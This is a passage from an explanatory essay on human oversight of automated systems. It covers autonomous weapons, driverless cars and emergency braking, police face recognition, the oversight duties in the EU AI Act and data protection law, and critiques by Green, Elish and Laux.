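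Suppose that two civilian vehicles an hour enter each square kilometre, and that a weapon mistakes 1% of them for tanks. Over 10 square kilometres and six hours, it would encounter 120 civilian vehicles. If its mistakes were independent, the chance of striking at least one would be

1 − 0.99¹²⁰ ≈ 70%

In one square kilometre over half an hour, it would encounter one vehicle, and the chance would be 1%. A cap on the number of strikes would limit the total damage but not prevent the first mistake.

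The type of target matters because facts can change after the commander's decision. A warship remains a military object, but a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be carrying civilians by the afternoon. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) uses the bus example to argue for restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. It also calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, who may be wounded or surrendering when the weapon fires.

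The *Rolling Text* (2025) of the CCW GGE on LAWS, a UN expert group's draft that has not yet led to treaty negotiations, would also stop a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention. If a weapon did so, the limits its commander had assessed would no longer apply. Most current autonomous weapons have both kinds of control, since almost all also have an operator who can intervene.

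A police watchlist can go out of date in the same way. If a wanted man hands himself in after officers compile the list, the software will keep flagging him and anyone who resembles him. The strike on the school in Minab shows how much harm outdated information can do. Giving each entry an expiry date would force someone to recheck it.

### Safe stops and safety monitors

A machine that cannot continue, and has no time to ask for help, needs a default action. For a car, this is usually to reach a minimal risk condition by stopping somewhere out of the way. Designers have to rank the possible stopping places. A car park is safer than the hard shoulder, which is safer than a traffic lane, but safer places take longer to reach and require more of the car to be working. A car with a weak network connection might drive on to a car park, while one that has lost its forward sensors might have to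 stop where it is.

Some machines have no safe default. A face recognition system can default to raising no alert, but an aircraft in flight cannot stop, and air defences that hold fire may let a real missile through.

A safety monitor is a separate, simpler program that checks what the main system is about to do and blocks anything that breaks a rule. One such rule, which engineers at the company Mobileye published in 2017, sets a minimum distance to the car ahead. If both cars travel at speed v, a simplified version is

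d = vt + v² ÷ 2b_own − v² ÷ 2b_front

Here t is the car's response time, b_own is the braking it can reliably achieve and b_front is the hardest the car ahead might brake. At 29 metres per second, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, b_own of 4 metres per second squared and b_front of 8, the minimum distance is 67 metres. If engineers assume that their own car can brake at 6 instead of 4, the distance falls to 32 metres. Engineers make this choice long before anyone gets in the car, and it could decide whether the car crashes on a wet road.

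People can check a rule like this far more thoroughly than a neural network. But the monitor needs its own source of information. If it relies on the main system's list of detected objects, both programs will miss any pedestrian who is not on that list. The US Air Force's F-16 fighters carry a monitor that compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If the pilot has not pulled up by the last moment, the monitor does so and then returns control. The map does not depend on what the pilot has noticed, and it stays accurate because terrain rarely changes.

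### Audits of logged decisions

After the event, auditors can study only what the machine recorded. Amendments to new UN rules for driverless cars require the cars to record images from 7 seconds before an event to 7 seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. In Tempe, this would have covered everything from the first detection to the impact. UN News (2026) reports that the rules also require manufacturers to keep monitoring how their vehicles perform on the road.

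Some problems, such as unfair treatment of a group, show up only in data from many decisions, as Gaube and colleagues point out. However, a small sample can easily miss rare errors. A system that makes 100,000 decisions a day and gets one in 10,000 wrong makes 70 errors a week. An auditor who checks a random 1% of the week's decisions has about a 50% chance of finding none of them. Checking every complaint and every case of hard braking would find more errors, but would miss those that led to neither.

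### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking leaves no time for approval. Suppose a car travelling at 15 metres per second approaches a stationary car and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. To stop in time, it must start braking at least 0.9 seconds before it would hit. If approval took the 1.95 seconds that the attentive driver needed in the lorry example, the system would have to request it 2.9 seconds before impact, at a distance of 43 metres. Many drivers at that distance would be about to brake anyway, so many of the requests would be unnecessary, whereas a system that can brake without approval can wait for stronger evidence.

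People still make the important decisions, but they make them earlier. Engineers choose the level of certainty required before the car brakes, and how late and how hard it brakes. The relevant facts are few and measurable, and almost everyone agrees that the car should not hit what is in front of it.

The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), run jointly by carmakers and the US government, has measured the results. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness* (2025) combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police crash reports from 16 states. The method compares crashes that the feature should prevent with control crashes that it should not affect. In its simplest form,

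reduction = 1 − (R₁ ÷ C₁) ÷ (R₀ ÷ C₀)

R is the number of relevant crashes and C is the number of control crashes, with 1 marking cars that have the feature and 0 marking cars that don't. The control crashes help account for differences in how much people drive. Cars with automatic braking had 49% fewer crashes in which they ran into the vehicle ahead. The reduction grew from 46% for 2015–2017 models to 52% for 2021–2023 models.

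PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) then looked at how serious the crashes were.

| Crash | Severity | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Into the vehicle ahead | All | 49.1% |
| Into the vehicle ahead | Moderate injury or worse | 55.3% |
| Into a pedestrian, cyclist or similar | At least a possible injury | 8.5% |
| Into a pedestrian, cyclist or similar | Moderate injury or worse | 7.9% |
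| Into a pedestrian, cyclist or similar | Serious or fatal injury | 10.0% |

The last figure is especially uncertain because there were relatively few such crashes. Pedestrians may be harder to protect because they are smaller than cars and can step out suddenly.

Automatic braking may not account for all of these reductions. Every car that had it also had a collision warning, so some drivers may have braked in response to the warning before the system did. On the other hand, the researchers knew only whether a car was built with automatic braking, not whether it was switched on. If some drivers had turned it off, the figures understate its effect when it is on.

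The 49% figure also leaves out much of the harm from false activations, because it counts only crashes in which the equipped car struck another vehicle. It excludes crashes in which the equipped car brakes for nothing and is hit from behind. There is no good public count of false activations. In 2022, NHTSA began investigating about 1.7 million Hondas after 278 complaints of braking with nothing in the way, six of which mentioned collisions with minor injuries. Complaints can't show how often false activations happen, since many drivers never report them.

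If one false activation in 200 caused a crash as bad as those the system prevents, automatic braking would still reduce harm as long as it produced fewer than 200 false activations for each crash it prevented. Drivers might switch it off at a much lower rate of false activations. Uber added a one-second delay before hard braking to deal with the same trade-off.

### Objections and replies

Nobody can foresee every scene, so a machine will sometimes encounter one that its limits do not cover. Supporters of advance control reply that people should narrow the limits until they can foresee nearly everything that matters, and not use the machine outside them. This makes the machine less useful, so its owners have a reason to widen the limits again. The ICRC already sees a trend towards looser constraints on where militaries use autonomous weapons and against what. Supporters also argue that a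 human operator would be too slow to help, which is often true but does not establish that the machine should be allowed to act.

A stop intended to be safe can be dangerous. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by the company Cruise. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over as programmed, dragging her about 6 metres. Cars that stop in a traffic lane can also block emergency crews, as some did during the city's power cut.

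Such stops may not even count as failures. SAE, an engineering standards body, pointed out in April 2026 that the draft UN rules did not require manufacturers to report a stop in an unsafe place, or conflicts on the way to one (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)). The best reply to this objection is that stopping only has to be less dangerous than driving on, and that a stationary car gives people time to think. Cruise's car had already stopped before it began to pull over. If it had been designed to stay there until a person had looked at the camera images, controls set in advance would have governed only the first second, and a person would have decided what the car did next.

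Responsibility can also be split so that nobody has enough of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. No one has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility, so the system fails the tracing condition. An organisation could reduce this risk by making one person responsible for each limit, training them and giving them the power to withdraw the system. Putting an operator at the controls does not solve the problem if that person has no power to prevent the harm.

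### Decisions that suit advance control

Control set in advance works best when sensors can measure the facts that matter, people agree beforehand on how to respond to them, and those facts are unlikely to change before the machine acts. Braking for a stationary car and shooting down a missile heading for a warship in the open sea both meet these conditions. An acceptable default action also helps, because the machine can take it when the sensor data are inconclusive.

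Control set in advance works badly when the right action depends on context or on what someone intends. A sensor can detect a raised arm, but a commander cannot specify beforehand every way a soldier might surrender. A watchlist cannot settle whether an officer should arrest the person in front of them, but police can let software choose which faces to examine because the officer still has time to ask questions. If a decision needs that kind of judgement and leaves no time for it, faster supervision will not help. The designers have to gain time, for example by slowing a vehicle, or keep the machine out of situations where it would have to decide.

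## What laws and rules require of the human supervisor

Lawmakers have often required a human supervisor without specifying how much time, information or practice that person must have. The most detailed general rules are in the European Union's AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems such as remote face recognition and much of the software that helps doctors read scans. Article 14 governs how companies design these systems, and Article 26 how organisations use them. The Act is already law, but most of these duties do not apply yet.

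### Article 14, duty by duty

*Article 14*, as published on the European Commission's page, requires a provider (the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name) to design the system so that people can "effectively" oversee it during use. The provider must also enable the supervisor to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

The supervisor must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it for faults. A manual can cover part of this, for example by warning that face recognition works poorly in glare, but only a local test can show how software will perform on a hospital's own patients.

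The requirement that supervisors **remain aware of automation bias** is a weak remedy on its own, since Bahner and colleagues found that warning people about an aid's failures worked less well than letting them see it fail. This duty also falls on the provider, although the customer controls many of the conditions that encourage the bias, such as quotas and short staffing. The duty would be hard to enforce, because to prove that a supervisor was biased, a regulator would need to know what that person would have decided without the machine.

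The supervisor must be able to interpret the output correctly with the tools available. Heat maps are one such tool, but in Kim and colleagues' bird experiment, people who saw them still accepted more than half of the network's wrong predictions.

The supervisor must be able to ignore, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system at all. An override button alone is not enough. The EDPS points out that operators may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it turns out to have been right.

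The supervisor must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Article 14 sets no limit on how long the system may take to halt.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the duties of deployers, the organisations that use a system. Deployers must choose and support supervisors who have the necessary competence, training and authority, but they remain free to organise their own staff and resources.

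Neither article sets a minimum time per decision or a maximum number of alerts or machines per person. At Cannes, one officer per shift faced an alarm about every 28 seconds. A regulator or a court would have to decide whether anyone could "effectively" oversee software under those conditions. A European technical standard on human oversight may supply some detail, but it was still under development in December 2025, according to the *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency.

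### When the duties apply

The duties were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force six days earlier and postponed them because the technical standards and many national authorities were not ready.

| System | When Articles 14 and 26 apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification | From 2 December 2027 |
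| High-risk products under the laws in Annex I, Section A, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Products under the laws in Annex I, Section B, such as cars, aircraft and machinery | Not directly; separate laws for each sector apply |
| Systems already on the market before the relevant date | Only after a significant change to their design |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

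The exemption for older systems covers a whole type and model, so a company that lawfully sells one unit before the deadline can go on selling identical ones afterwards. A shopping centre could therefore buy a new face recognition system in 2029 that is exempt from Article 14, provided its design dates from before December 2027. Other laws, including data protection law, would still apply.

The amendments also moved machinery from Section A to Section B. Factory robots with stop buttons, which could serve as a clear example for Article 14, will instead come under machinery rules. The European Commission must add equivalent requirements to those rules by August 2028.

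The same law softened a general duty to train staff. Organisations must now "take measures to support" their staff's knowledge of AI, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The law left Article 26 unchanged, so a deployer of a high-risk system will still need competent supervisors.

### Two people for one face

Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance, usually by their faces, without their active involvement. Article 14 adds a stricter rule for systems that do this, which bars the deployer from acting on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it.

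Two people can catch many more errors than one. The Australian passport officers in the experiment by White, Kemp and colleagues accepted 14% of photographs that showed someone else. If two officers made independent mistakes, both would accept a wrong photograph about 2% of the time (0.14 × 0.14). The rule also leaves more correct matches unconfirmed, because both people must agree. If each independently confirms 90% of correct matches, together they confirm 81%.

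The officers' mistakes would not be independent, as with remote agents judging the same video of a school bus. Both officers would also know that the software had found a match, and the check would be weaker still if the second knew the first one's answer. The Act's preamble, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows one of the two to be the person operating the system and suggests that automatic entries in the system's log could be enough to record the checks. Log entries showing that two people pressed a button would not prove that either of them compared the faces.

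The two-person check also does not apply to police, border, migration or asylum authorities where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. A country could therefore exempt its police while a private security firm still had to follow the rule.

### Live face recognition by police

Separate rules on live police use have applied since February 2025. Article 5, which artificialintelligenceact.eu also reproduces, bans police from using live biometric identification in public places except for three purposes:

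- searching for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a terrorist attack or a specific and imminent threat to life or safety
- finding people suspected of listed serious offences that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

A country must first pass a law allowing such use. The police then need permission from a judge or an independent authority for each use. In an emergency they can start without permission, but they must apply for it within 24 hours. If it is refused, they must stop at once and delete the results. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of a person they are specifically looking for. Most of these controls are set in advance, and they restrict police far more than the duty to have someone check each match.

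Article 5 also prohibits any decision with an adverse legal effect on a person that is based "solely" on the system's output. Article 26 applies the same rule to police searches of recorded images. An officer who glances at two photographs before making an arrest could claim that the decision was not based solely on the software. How much the rule protects people depends on what courts expect of that officer.

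The AI Act does not govern British police. When the Home Office opened a consultation on a dedicated legal framework in December 2025, forces in England and Wales were relying on common-law powers, general data protection and human rights law, and their own policies.

The Court of Appeal had already found gaps in that arrangement in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). It ruled the force's use of live facial recognition unlawful, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. The force pointed out that officers reviewed every match before acting. The judges called this an important safeguard, but held that it did not satisfy the force's separate duty to find out whether the software was biased, and added that people also make mistakes when identifying faces.

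### Meaningful involvement in data protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A separate directive sets a similar rule for police.

An organisation could easily avoid this rule if any human signature were enough. European data protection authorities therefore advised, in guidelines revised in 2018, that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. A court might treat a face match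 that officers almost always acted on in the same way, but the SCHUFA case was about credit, and different legislation applies to police.

The EDPS recommends a similar approach, though not as an interpretation of the law. It says deployers should treat a system as if it were acting alone when operators rely heavily on its recommendations. One example it gives is a program that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decisions but frequently followed the program's ratings.

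Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The Act also lets organisations make more decisions by machine alone, as long as the people affected can challenge the result and have a human intervene. It keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, including biometric data used to identify someone.

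Challenging a decision afterwards can restore a cancelled benefit, but it gives much less protection to someone police have already stopped in the street, and none to a pedestrian a car has failed to detect.

### Remote operators on the road

UN Regulation 157 gives the driver time to respond by requiring the car to wait before it starts to stop. Lawmakers have also begun to define the remote supervisor's job for cars with nobody at the wheel.

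Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a "technical supervisor" for each vehicle. This person must be able to switch off the automated driving remotely, and must assess any manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes when it cannot continue by itself. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle constantly. If the connection fails, the vehicle must put itself into a minimal risk condition.

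A California law in effect since July 2026 addresses the trouble San Francisco dispatchers had reaching Waymo, including one call to its hotline that went unanswered for 53 minutes. Driverless-car companies must run a dedicated telephone line for emergency services and fit their vehicles with a voice link to a remote human operator. When officials ask a company to keep an area clear, it has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.

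Texas is also tightening its rules after robotaxis blocked emergency crews. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) lists licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets among the new requirements. An emergency response plan will work only if enough remote staff are free to carry it out when hundreds of cars need help at once. China's staffing guideline is one remote safety officer for every three driverless taxis.

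Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat of an authorised car generally cannot be prosecuted for the way it drives while it is driving itself. They become responsible again if the car signals them to take over and the time allowed for the handover runs out. For cars that need nobody in that seat, a licensed company is responsible for oversight. The government plans to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027. How well it protects drivers will depend on whether the handover period is long enough, and some participants in the Department for Transport's simulator study needed more than 10 seconds.

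### Judgement and control over weapons

The AI Act does not cover military, defence or national security uses. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* discuss this exclusion. The best-known national policy is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

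The directive does not require a person to approve each strike. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the United States said that the appropriate level of human judgment varies with the weapon, the situation and even the function within one weapon. It also argued that more manual control can make an attack less accurate. Most of the directive's safeguards apply before use, including realistic testing and training. Senior officials must also approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them. The department can waive that review when there is an urgent military need, and it exempts some defences that protect occupied bases and ships from sudden attack.

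The International Committee of the Red Cross and many governments want binding international limits that keep weapons under human control. Campaigners have called for "meaningful human control" since 2013, when the British organisation Article 36 popularised the phrase.

The two approaches could lead to different decisions about the same weapon. Suppose a commander wants to release a weapon that will spend six hours searching 10 square kilometres for tanks. The US directive could allow this if testing and intelligence supported it. The Red Cross would probably want a smaller area and a shorter time, to keep the possible strikes foreseeable. The word "appropriate" leaves the choice of area and time largely to the armed forces that want to use the weapon. "Meaningful" is no more precise by itself, so a treaty would need to specify the limits.

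The UN expert group that has been drafting rules had a mandate to report to a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva in November 2026. The convention's members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a binding agreement. The UN General Assembly votes by majority, and in December 2024 it backed further consultations on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, but its resolutions do not bind states.

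The directive and the UN talks focus on weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves. Systems such as Lavender and Maven propose targets for a person to approve, so rules written for autonomous weapons largely do not cover them.

### Whether required checks happen

A rule requiring a check has no effect if staff skip the check. In New York, police use face recognition mainly to search stored photographs for people who resemble someone in an image from an investigation. Unlike officers responding to a live alert, they have time for a second person to review the result.

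Police ran about 26,000 searches, and a third of them, roughly 8,700, skipped a supervisor's check, according to CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026). CaraComp sells face comparison software, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. The figure does not show how many of the unchecked results were wrong, or how carefully supervisors examined the others. But even a good check is much less useful when a third of searches skip it. If supervisors catch half of the wrong matches they review, and wrong matches are equally common in the unchecked searches, they catch only a third of all wrong matches.

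In August 2025, the Legal Aid Society, a lawyers' organisation, asked the NYPD's inspector general to investigate breaches of the department's face recognition rules (*Violations of NYPD's Facial Recognition Policies*, 2025). The department issued a revised policy, *Facial Recognition* (2026), the following February. A better-written policy helps only if someone also compares the number of searches with the number of recorded reviews. Software could enforce the review requirement more directly by withholding a possible match from detectives until a supervisor has approved it.

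A supervisor can complete a check and still miss important evidence. In April 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams after using face recognition in a public lewdness case. The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report* quotes him as saying that the suspect was 5 feet 6 inches tall, while he is 6 feet 2. A supervisor who compared only the two faces would not have noticed the height difference.

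The New York Times reported in 2025 that the victim had also picked Williams out of a set of photographs. The software had selected Williams because he resembled the man in the video, so the victim's choice was not independent confirmation. A witness is more likely to choose the wrong person when the police have searched a large database for a lookalike.

### Green's case against oversight rules

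In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that the evidence suggests people cannot do what most of these policies expect of them. The policies still create an impression of safety, he argues, which makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed or controversial systems and for agencies and suppliers to avoid responsibility for the results.

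Officials may approve police software that wrongly flags one group far more often than another, instead of demanding a better product, if they believe that officers will catch the errors. South Wales Police relied partly on officers' reviews when defending its system in court. The Court of Appeal's ruling shows that having a human reviewer does not always legitimise a system, at least when judges examine it closely.

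Green's argument is weaker where people have measurably improved the results or where a machine's errors are easy to see. He wants governments to stop treating oversight as a reason to adopt a system until they have evidence that the oversight works. He does not propose removing the supervisor, which would not necessarily make a flawed system safer.

### Elish and the operator in Tempe

Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure over which they had little control, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The title compares this person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. In both cases, public accounts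 emphasised operators' mistakes over the design of the systems they were using.

In March 2019, an Arizona prosecutor announced that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable for Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe. A grand jury indicted the operator of the Uber car, Rafaela Vasquez, for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and received three years of supervised probation.

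The outcome fits Elish's account in that only the person in the driving seat was convicted. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but it listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision of its operators as contributing factors.

However, Vasquez had some control, because an attentive operator might have stopped the car, so she was not as blameless as the strongest version of Elish's idea suggests. The better criticism is that the criminal law dealt with her lapse and left the decisions that made such a lapse likely to a safety investigation and a private settlement between Uber and Herzberg's family.

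The driver does not always bear all the blame. In August 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible and the driver two-thirds responsible for a fatal 2019 crash in which the driver, who was using Autopilot, had reached for a dropped phone. Civil courts can divide responsibility this way, while a criminal trial decides only whether the person or company charged is guilty. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act also addresses Elish's concern, by giving the person in the driving seat legal protection before any crash happens.

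### Institutions and proof before deployment

In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Johann Laux (2024) accepts that individual supervisors may lack competence or have the wrong incentives, but argues that better institutions can compensate. Democracies limit officials' terms, divide their powers and let courts review their decisions rather than simply trusting them to behave well. Laux proposes six principles for AI oversight based on this approach: justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limited institutional competence, justiciability and accountability, and transparency.

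In a police force, this could mean that the people who review face matches do not report to the detectives who want an arrest, serve fixed terms and must give reasons for their decisions. An outside body could then review a sample of their work. These measures would help most where decisions can wait. A committee cannot help a driver who has two seconds to brake, but it could decide beforehand whether the car should be allowed on that road.

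Green proposes a stricter condition. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify its use and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the case and decide whether to approve it. The burden of proof would move from the person harmed by a system to the agency that wants to use it.

Suppose a regulator wants 95% confidence that supervisors catch at least 90% of the machine's errors. A basic test could show this with 29 planted errors, if the supervisors caught them all. If their true catch rate were only 90%, their chance of catching all n planted errors would be 0.9ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 29. Showing a catch rate of at least 99% would take 299 planted errors without a miss. The test would also have to count the correct outputs that supervisors wrongly rejected.

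The main difficulty is making the test resemble the job. Supervisors who know they are being tested may be more alert than they would be at the end of a night shift. Langer and colleagues stress that such experiments are costly, so regulators could reserve them for uses in which an error can kill someone or deprive them of their liberty, and repeat them after major changes.

The Swedish mammography trial shows that large tests are possible. It counted the cancers that radiologists and software together found and missed, which matters more to a patient than whether the radiologist had a button to reject the software's advice.
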